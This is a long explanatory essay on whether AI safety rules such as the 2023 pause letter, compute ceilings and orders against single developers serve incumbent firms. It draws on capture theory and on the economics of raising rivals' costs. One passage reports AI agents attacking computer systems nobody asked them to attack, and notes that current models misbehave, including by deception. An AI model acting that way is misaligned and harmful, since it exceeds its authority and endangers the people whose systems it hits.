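# Are safety restrictions on AI a form of industry capture? Pausing research and pausing particular developers

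## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or the officials who apply them, serve the regulated industry, or some of the firms in it, at the public's expense. Economists developed the idea by studying oil refiners, truckers and airlines. Critics have regularly raised it against AI safety restrictions since March 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause on training the largest AI systems. They argue that such measures protect the companies already in the lead. Supporters reply that a danger can be real even if some companies profit from the response to it. The restrictions in dispute vary widely, and a firm that gains from one may lose from another. A government might halt a line of research, halt the training of the largest systems, order one named company to stop, require a licence, or forbid companies to publish certain models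 for download.

The AI models at issue are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, or weights, which developers set by training the models on data. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. There are few such companies, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers this convenient for government, which can oversee a handful of firms without a large new bureaucracy. Many frontier developers are also incumbents, firms that already hold a strong position in a market.

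An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer has less control over it than a company that sells access over the internet has over its own model. The developer often cannot monitor what users do, and users can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing. A rule that relies on such control will therefore be harder for open-weight developers to meet, whatever its drafters intended.

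Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers have used it as a rough proxy for capability, usually through a threshold, which is a level of compute, revenue or spending above which a rule applies. Ball points out that the frontier moves, so a threshold that covers only the largest firms today will in time cover smaller ones that may be unable to comply. Many thresholds also predate the heavy "reasoning" training that developers now add to existing models, and would have missed some models that were plainly at the frontier.

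### Who gains from a rule

The modern theory of capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971). Stigler, a Chicago economist, held that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He treated burdensome regulation as the exception. His paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

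Stigler lists four things a state can do for an industry: give it money, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products (or help complementary ones), and enforce prices. Industries often prefer the other favours to money because, he argues, newcomers would arrive to share a subsidy. He estimated that oil import quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, and that half that sum in cash would have satisfied the industry as much. Control over entry prevents newcomers from sharing the benefit. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He proposed as a general rule that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

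People who lose from a protective rule tolerate it because its gains are concentrated and its costs are diffuse. A few firms each have a great deal at stake, while millions of people each lose a little. Those people vote rarely, on every issue at once, and have little reason to study any single measure. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and the gratitude of consumers is not enough to keep that legislator in office.

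Some findings in the same article fit less well with the idea that large firms write rules against small ones. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received an allocation equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. He also expected regulation to fail or come late where the people it hurts can organise. He found that occupations selling mainly to businesses were licensed less often than those selling to the public, because businesses have the motive and the means to fight back. Many buyers of AI models are companies, so a rule that raised their costs would meet similar organised resistance.

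Stigler's evidence was not strong either. He showed that American states in the early 1930s set looser truck weight limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways faced less competition from trucks, which fits his theory. But states also set looser limits where the roads were better, as a state concerned only with its roads would. He conceded that his results on occupational licensing were not robust, with over half of the coefficients statistically insignificant. Carrigan and Coglianese conclude that he exaggerated the power of business over regulators. According to a 2021 essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, economists have since moved from this strong form of capture theory to a view in which interests compete and industry often opposes new rules.

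Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, was surprised to find that some companies did not want costly rules repealed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers quietly support them because they remove legal competition for a day. Regulators go along because a simple rule that treats everyone alike is easy to enforce and gives them fewer chances to make mistakes, even if it costs more than a flexible one. The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, has applied the comparison to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison explains how a coalition forms but doesn't settle whether the Baptists are right about alcohol.

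Yandle's bootleggers gain when a law shuts their competitors. A company can also gain from a rule that binds it too, and Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when. They consider one dominant firm facing many small rivals. Suppose a product standard raises the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) by ΔMC and the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. The rivals cut output and the price goes up. Even with its own sales unchanged, the dominant firm profits if

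ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)] > ΔAC

where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ how strongly the rivals' output responds to price. The left side is the price increase. Take a leader with half the market, ε = 1 and εₛ = 2, so that the divisor is 2. A standard that costs the rivals $10 a unit and the leader $3 lifts the price by $5, and the leader is $2 a unit better off. If buyers are more ready to go elsewhere, with ε = 3, the price rises by only $2.50 and the leader loses 50 cents a unit by the same standard. For AI, then, much depends on whether customers can turn to models outside the rule's reach, such as foreign or freely downloadable ones.

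Compliance often brings fixed costs, which do not grow with output. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2016) shows that in many models of markets with few firms, a company can profit by raising fixed costs for everyone, even when its own rise as much as its rivals' or more, because some rivals then leave the market.

Salop and Scheffman separate three questions: whether the dominant firm profits, whether rivals suffer, and whether consumers lose. The answers can differ. If a standard makes buyers value the product more, they may be better off even at a higher price. The analysis counts only effects on buyers and sellers, so it would leave out the main benefit of a rule against catastrophic accidents, which is meant mostly to protect people who are neither.

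### Motive, process and effect

Regulatory capture does not require bribery. Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research covers officials who move between agencies and the firms they oversee, lobbying by supplying information, and outright pressure. One family of models has three tiers, in which a legislature delegates to a regulator, the regulator learns things about the firm that the legislature cannot see, and the firm has reason to reward the regulator's silence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI policy, where gaps in expertise and control over the agenda can produce capture without corruption.

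Capture also comes in degrees. In the conclusion to a 2014 volume of studies on capture, Moss and Carpenter write that it is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional" and that the older, more extreme diagnoses no longer have compelling evidence behind them. Calling regulation "captured" is therefore not very informative without specifying how far, in which provisions, and compared with what rule the public would otherwise have had.

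In arguments about AI, "capture" can refer to three different claims, about motive (people who advocate a rule want to profit from it), process (the industry shaped the rule) or effect (the rule favours incumbents over the public). Critics could make any of these claims about, for example, a law that requires an outside laboratory to test every model above some compute threshold before release.

- Motive without the rest: a leading developer campaigns for the law in the hope of slowing a rival. Legislators ignore its draft and write their own, the developer ends up bearing most of the cost, and the tests catch dangerous models.
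- Process without the rest: the government has no specialists, so company engineers write the test procedure. They want to prevent accidents, and the procedure turns out cheap for small firms and effective.
- Effect without the rest: legislators act alone after an accident, against the wishes of every large company. They set a flat testing fee so high that half the small developers close, and the tests find nothing.

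Claims about motive, process and effect each need different evidence. The best evidence of motive is internal correspondence, or a company's conduct when its interest conflicts with its stated reason. For example, if a developer stops supporting a law once an amendment exempts its smaller rivals, that suggests it wanted the law to burden them, whereas continued support is consistent with sincere belief. A company's potential gain is weak evidence by itself, since a sincere company may gain too. Evidence of process includes meeting records, successive drafts compared with industry submissions, and the careers of the officials involved. Assessing effect requires comparing market entry, prices and market shares before and after the law, or in places with and without it, and weighing the results against the harm that the law prevented.

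Effect matters most, because capture by definition comes at the public's expense, and a rule can favour incumbents and still leave the public better off. Process distinguishes capture from bad drafting, which can be just as harmful. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) model a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. They find that even without capture, a badly designed minimum for safety spending can lower overall safety, because the first company cuts its own effort and relies on what the law requires of the second. Motive is mainly a reason to look harder at effect and process.

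A charge of regulatory capture can be about too little regulation as easily as too much. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly about capture that leaves AI with weak rules, lopsided rules or none. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends equal scepticism toward companies that argue for regulation and companies that argue against it, because anyone with an interest in avoiding rules can also allege capture.

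### Are AI safety rules especially easy to capture?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, makes the fullest philosophical case that safety restrictions on AI are a form of industry capture. Metcalf defines capture as using economic or political power to enrich oneself unjustly through regulation. This definition requires motive, process and effect together, so a critic who adopts it must prove more than that a law suits large companies. Metcalf concludes that caution is needed, and also reviews and criticises proposals that might reduce capture.

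The harms of capture, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, are entrenched incumbents, weaker competition, and unjust barriers that hurt small developers and the public. The injustice is clearest when a small developer who has endangered nobody loses a business to a rule that doesn't improve safety. Customers then pay more and have less choice. If the captured rule is also weak, the public still faces the original risk but wrongly believes that someone has dealt with it.

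*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law professor's case against writing new statutes for new technologies, gives three reasons, drawn from Metcalf, why AI is vulnerable to capture: innovation is rapid, companies know more than regulators, and the industry is concentrated. Dickinson applies these reasons to "AI and other high-tech industries", so they aren't specific to AI. Aircraft makers and drug companies also know more than the officials who inspect them, and their industries are concentrated too, but few people conclude that aircraft should fly uncertified. The reasons support care in designing a regulator for nearly any technical field. They also don't lead to a single remedy. Metcalf wants safeguards around AI rules, while Dickinson would rely on general law, such as liability for harm, applied by courts case by case. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, so they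 are poorly suited to a harm that nobody could repair or compensate.

Metcalf's case is stronger for AI because the companies that know most about the danger also sell the product. A government that wants advice on what to restrict has to ask the firms it would restrict, or build expertise that it lacks. Ball qualifies this by noting that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work, so the companies' advantage in knowledge about the largest risks is smaller than it looks.

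The other feature is the lack of a record to check. An aviation regulator can count crashes, and a drug regulator can compare patients who took the medicine with patients who did not. There is no such data for a rule meant to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe. Its costs to small developers would appear within a year or two, in closures and prices, but its benefit would remain an estimate, and much of the expertise needed to make that estimate is inside the companies concerned. As a result, an ineffective rule that protects incumbents could stay in place for a long time, and critics could also go on accusing a rule that works of being a product of capture.

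## The 2023 pause letter and the suspicion about its motives

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter attracted accusations of self-interest within days, and eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures.

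The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system following the protocols was meant to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also contains a longer programme for governments, including new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. None of these measures requires a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a liability rule would apply to far more companies than the pause.

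The pause was narrow. The institute described it as "not a pause on AI development in general", and repeated the point on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Companies could keep selling systems already on the market and continue other research and development. Only a "very small pool of actors" could train anything above the ceiling. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom the institute consulted on the text, complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people were misreading the letter as a ban on AI research.

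The letter's weak point was that it set the ceiling at GPT-4. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cites, objected that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold, but it named no figure. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so only OpenAI, whose model defined the limit, knew exactly what that limit was.

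### Who would have gained from a ceiling at GPT-4

Many people noticed that the letter set its threshold at a single company's most advanced model. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, published on 30 March, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2023) argued that the call was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give other companies time to catch up, including several that employed signatories. If the drafters had wanted to minimise risk, he wrote, they could have chosen a much lower threshold, which would also have restricted the companies that were behind. He added that they should have asked for longer than six months, because democracies can't pass the laws the institute wanted that quickly.

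The same ceiling supports the opposite suspicion, that the pause would have favoured OpenAI, the incumbent. During the pause nobody could have trained anything better than GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. Google and Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers, could at best have matched it. If either had been about to overtake OpenAI, the pause would have prevented it. On this reading, the ceiling resembled the control over entry that Stigler thought every powerful industry would seek.

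Both suspicions probably overestimate the effect of a six-month pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If that was true, a halt to large training runs would have set OpenAI back less than Spinellis supposed, particularly since the company could have continued its research and preparation. The institute, asked about foreign competitors, said that six months was too short for others to catch up. Applied to companies, that answer weakens the first suspicion. It also seems to support the second, since OpenAI would have kept its lead, but if nobody could have closed that lead in six months, OpenAI would have kept it without a pause too.

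### Musk, Mostaque and the dates

Critics also looked at who had signed. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and had an obvious interest in the market leader, OpenAI, pausing. Elon Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 after a struggle over control, and was setting up a competitor by March 2023.

- 9 March 2023: the date on a Nevada filing that registers a company called X.AI, with Musk as its sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*.
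- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: the date on the open letter.
- 28 March: the day the institute published the letter, according to four researchers who replied to it that week. The institute says that someone had shared the text on social media before its embargo ended.
- Mid-April: newspapers report the Nevada filing. Dawn (2023), a Pakistani daily, adds that Musk had bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned.
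- 12 July: Musk publicly announces the company, now called xAI.

Dawn reported that the founding came "several weeks" before Musk signed, while OpenAI later wrote "days". The founding came 13 days before the date on the letter and just under three weeks before the letter was published.

These dates show that Musk had an unannounced competing company when he publicly backed a halt to work on models more powerful than his competitor's best. Readers of the letter would have wanted to know about this conflict of interest, but it doesn't show why he signed. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and trusts himself more than others to build it might do the same. His purchases didn't contradict the letter either, because a new company with no model could train for months without coming near the letter's limit.

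OpenAI (2025) made the accusation formally two years later, in a counterclaim to a lawsuit Musk had brought against it. Its lawyers wrote that the moratorium's effect would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". They also alleged that a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents, presenting Musk as a concerned former donor without disclosing his new company. If that is accurate, his conduct is better evidence of motive than the company's incorporation date. But the allegation comes from his opponent in the lawsuit, and OpenAI made its allegations about other people's conduct only "upon information and belief".

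A separate claim is that Musk used the letter itself for his own ends. The evidence is mostly financial. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor. But the institute says its own staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Other signatories learned of it only when they were asked to sign. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, said Musk did not help draft it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow the competition "quite hilarious" and added: "This is not about one company." His denial is not independent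 evidence either, but a grant made two years earlier shows only that Musk might have had influence.

Some campaigners did want to stop one company. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to halt new GPT releases. Such a halt would have affected competition far more unevenly than a pause binding every lab.

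### What the other signatories wanted

Musk was one of thousands of signatories. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through interviews. Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, though he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

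The signatories signed the letter to get attention. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to be cautious in a race that no company could safely quit on its own, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Several were themselves worried about concentrated power. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said that a few AI companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states.

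Commercial motives are a poor explanation for why this group signed, because people who don't expect a pause aren't counting on profits from one. But the group is small and self-selected, and it includes many academics, who had little to gain commercially anyway, so we can't infer from their answers what the heads of competing AI companies had in mind. Their answers do show that a signature was weak evidence of support for the ceiling, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many experts wanted it. Pranksters also added the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, before the institute began to verify signatures.

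### Objections from researchers

LeCun opposed the letter. In an online conversation that April with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, he compared the call for delay to "a new wave of obscurantism". He favoured regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but saw no sense in regulating research, which produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. He thought human-level AI was so far off that planning its safety was like designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. Ng added that better models would help in education and health care. He said that companies competing so fiercely would not stop voluntarily, and that a government-imposed pause would be "terrible innovation policy".

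The institute replied to the point about research that the pause left nearly all of it alone. LeCun had partly granted this, since he said in the same conversation that OpenAI's current work was product development and no longer research. By his own distinction, then, the letter mainly targeted the kind of activity he was prepared to see regulated, although he would have regulated it when a product was released and the institute would have stopped it at training. The difference in timing matters if a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

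They also disagreed about historical precedent. The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed rules for resuming them. Ng thought that pause was reasonable, because a pathogen can escape from a laboratory and no government can then switch it off. He considered an AI escape implausible for decades at least, and pointed out that governments can order companies to shut down their servers. His timescale now looks too long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But a six-month pause that began in March 2023 would have ended long before such agents existed.

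LeCun's opposition to the letter is also hard to explain if motives follow from interests. Meta was behind OpenAI in language models, and on Spinellis's account a company in that position should have welcomed the letter. Meta could have feared regulation more than it feared OpenAI, or had other plans for its models, but a theory of motive that can explain both support and opposition by the same sort of company doesn't explain much.

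Reuters reported on 31 March that four experts whose research the letter cites had also expressed concern about it. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued that existing AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change, and said that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". She found it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a warning about misinformation, which had reportedly risen on Twitter since he bought the company. Mitchell thought the letter promoted priorities and a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. Tegmark replied that citing researchers means only that they support that particular sentence, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose research the letter also cites, stood by it, saying it was sensible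 to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

Mitchell and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, also published a joint answer to the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracts from harms that companies are already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products do.

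Spinellis thought the pause would move money from one AI company to others. Gebru and colleagues made a different charge. They thought exaggerated accounts of what AI can do help the whole industry by making its products look formidable and shifting responsibility from the builders to the machines. In their view, the public loses by getting the wrong regulation, or none, and it matters little which company is ahead.

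The institute responded that the two kinds of concern are compatible. Its FAQ lists discrimination, misinformation, effects on labour and the concentration of economic power as serious harms, and mentions its support for the European Union's AI Act. Gebru and colleagues also overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms. The letter opens with a warning about propaganda and recommends watermarking, which they also endorse, along with audits and liability. But it omits the workers and the data entirely, and the six-month pause got most of the attention among its proposals. Neither side answered the empirical question of whether the call for a pause drew political effort away from disclosure rules.

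Some opponents offered a different programme altogether. The open-research group LAION, for example, responded with a petition for a publicly funded research facility.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The leading companies had not asked for the pause. On the day the news broke, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. Altman later said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". So in March and April, critics usually accused challengers of wanting to hold back the leader.

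On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories besides Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The people warning of catastrophe now included the heads of leading AI companies. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a US Senate committee that he favoured licences for the most capable models. Critics connected the two events and argued that the leaders were describing their own technology as an extinction risk in order to get rules that newcomers could not afford.

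If motive, process and effect are considered separately, the May statement gives little support to the suspicion of industry capture. It contains no specific rule, ceiling or licence, so it can't raise anyone's costs by itself. Its commercial effect would depend on what legislators did next. The critics had better evidence about motive. Altman had criticised a letter that would have stopped his company's largest training runs, and then signed a statement that required nothing of him. A sincere executive could reply that no company can realistically stop alone, so it makes sense to sign a call for governments to take the danger seriously. Both accounts fit what happened in May, and only the companies' conduct over a specific, costly law could show which is right.

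### After the six months

There was no pause. On the letter's first anniversary, the institute noted that companies had instead invested vast sums in infrastructure to train still larger models. Tegmark told the Guardian in September 2023 that many executives had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a race to the bottom, and that no company could stop alone. He still considered the letter a success because governments had begun to pay attention. The institute had also written in its FAQ at the outset that it believed the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. This explanation is convenient for everyone involved, and it is hard to test because an executive who wants a pause behaves the same way as one who only claims to in private.

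Amodei returned to the question in a September 2026 essay, where he proposes slowing the frontier without halting it. He thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them for such dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He argues that current models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and that an extra year or two would now be valuable.

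This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, but it leaves out the other things the institute wanted done during the pause. Even without a dangerous model to study, labs could have agreed on common protocols, and governments could have started to set up regulators and auditors. The institute conceded that six months would not have been enough, but some of those institutions might have been further along when more capable systems arrived.

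Amodei's change of view has revived the old suspicion, this time about Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is now winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A critic could say that Amodei saw a point in slowing down only once his company was ahead. But the complaint in 2023 was that a pause would benefit companies behind OpenAI, and by that reasoning Anthropic should have favoured one then. Musk and Altman, who took opposite sides over the 2023 letter, both responded favourably to Amodei's new essay.

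Amodei still rejects a pause as such. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes him as calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. He and his colleagues want AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If those negotiations fail, they want it to resume slowly.

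## Pausing research, pausing frontier training and pausing one developer

Campaigners use the word "pause" for different demands, from the 2023 letter's narrow ceiling to the complete stop that Lifland wants. Regulators have also halted single companies, usually under laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. A critic who says that a pause protects the leading companies needs to say which kind they mean, because some kinds would hurt those companies most.

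### Research pauses

The usual precedents for pausing research come from biology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The request had no legal force, but scientists followed it. The moratorium ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference in California, where participants agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded.

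The rules bound universities more tightly than companies, which mattered in the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Stephen Hall's history of the race, *Invisible Frontiers*, describes how Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its experiments to a high-security military laboratory in England in 1978 because it worked with copies of the natural human gene. Genentech, then a two-year-old start-up, built the gene chemically. The rules did not cover synthetic DNA, and Genentech won. The rules helped this newcomer, but they weren't the only reason it won, since contamination also spoiled the Harvard group's work in England.

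The second precedent was a funding pause. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once the US health department had a procedure for reviewing individual projects. A funder can enforce a pause by withholding money, but only on researchers who depend on that money. A similar pause on AI funding would affect universities but leave the frontier developers, which have private money, free to continue.

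Some proposals for AI would also restrict private research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or that would make the agreement harder to verify. The prohibition would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms. It argues that better algorithms and cheaper chips will eventually let people train dangerous models on consumer hardware, where no inspector could find them. It compares enforcing such a limit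 to enforcing bans on illegal pornography.

Universities and small groups would probably lose most from such a broad ban. They have little computing power, so their best chance of contributing is to find cleverer methods, which the ban would cover. They also learn from published work, while a leading company could keep using unpublished methods it discovered before the ban. The effect of a ban on AI research is closer to industry capture than that of the 2023 letter, even though leading companies did not propose the ban. Limiting large training runs at the same time would reduce the leaders' advantage, because their unpublished methods would be worth less.

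A ban on a particular line of research can have the opposite effect. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI systems with little human involvement. A university can study this, but only companies with the strongest models and a great deal of computing power can do much of it, so a ban would mainly burden the leading companies.

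### A ceiling on frontier training

PauseAI's main proposal would limit how powerful a general AI system any developer could train, but it would not ban research. Under the October 2024 version, nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in medical images, are exempt. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve training runs and deployments, under a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. To catch violators, governments would track chips, inspect data centres, monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to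 start without waiting for the treaty.

No event triggers this pause, and it has no end date. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may be unsolvable, in which case the ceiling would be permanent. It says even a provably safe system would need strong democratic control, because it considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* instead describes a treaty under which the pause would begin when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, decide that the risks have become unacceptable. Waiting for that decision spares companies the cost of a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but it also makes the institutes a much more attractive target for lobbying, since one finding would stop the whole industry.

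A ceiling formally treats all developers alike, but some have already trained models above it. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. PauseAI's compute limit would stop a newcomer from repeating even that training run, and leading companies now sell far more capable models. If those companies could keep selling them, no newcomer could legally train an equal, and the ceiling would protect the leading companies much as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected the established airlines. The requirement to approve deployments would remove this protection only if the agency applied it to models already on the market.

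A pause on frontier training would also hurt the leaders it protects, because their investors are betting on future models that the ceiling would forbid. Developers below the ceiling could keep improving their models and cutting prices, and the makers of open-weight models could give away anything up to it. A company that expected to pull further ahead would lose from such a pause, while one that expected its rivals to overtake it might gain.

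The level of the ceiling also determines how many small developers it affects. PauseAI wants the agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, and gives 1 billion parameters as an example. By a common rule of thumb, training such a model takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, which one modern data-centre chip can perform in a few days. University laboratories and hobbyists would therefore need permission for work far below the ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, sets out a draft agreement in which monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP and prohibition at 10²⁴. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 32 chips reach the monitoring level in nine days, which many university departments could manage. A well-funded start-up could run the 1,000 chips needed to reach the prohibited level in about a month.

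Safety is one reason to set the limit low. The LessWrong essay *AI breakout time* explains that existing models already help researchers build their successors, so each further step toward dangerous capabilities takes less time than the last. If the limit is high, someone who breaks it could reach those capabilities before inspectors can respond. The limit may also have to fall over time. PauseAI admits in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that it can't be certain 10²⁵ FLOP is safe, because better data and algorithms make smaller models more capable. A sincere regulator could therefore end up restricting small developers step by step, without any influence from large ones.

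Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, worries about a different concentration of power. He distinguishes restraint by one developer alone from collective restraint, where several slow down together or a government requires them to. He thinks only collective restraint can stop a race, but someone needs the authority to enforce it, and most of the pressure to centralise power comes from that need. He is comparatively optimistic about national regulation, which can use existing governments, and more worried about international enforcement. In his scenario, a state or an international body might gain power without any AI company benefiting, which would be a serious drawback of a pause but not industry capture.

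### Orders against one developer

On 30 March 2023, within days of the 2023 letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. The authority was concerned about a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, false statements about people, and the lack of age checks. In April it published a list of conditions. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April, by adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

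The order applied only to OpenAI, so GPT-4 stayed available in Italy through Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that more people in Italy began using tools that get around internet blocks. A four-week halt in one country was too short to change OpenAI's position in the market. The authority had already used the same power against the much smaller maker of the companion chatbot Replika, and has since used it against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so it hasn't targeted only leaders or only challengers.

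In the United States, the Center for AI and Digital Policy made its request to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on the same day as the Italian order. It argued that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a danger to privacy and public safety, and it filed under the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. It asked the FTC to block further commercial GPT releases until OpenAI satisfied the agency's guidance on AI, and to require independent assessments before deployment. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI that July but never ordered a halt, and OpenAI kept releasing models. Had the complaint succeeded, Anthropic and Google, which had both just released chatbots, could have kept releasing models.

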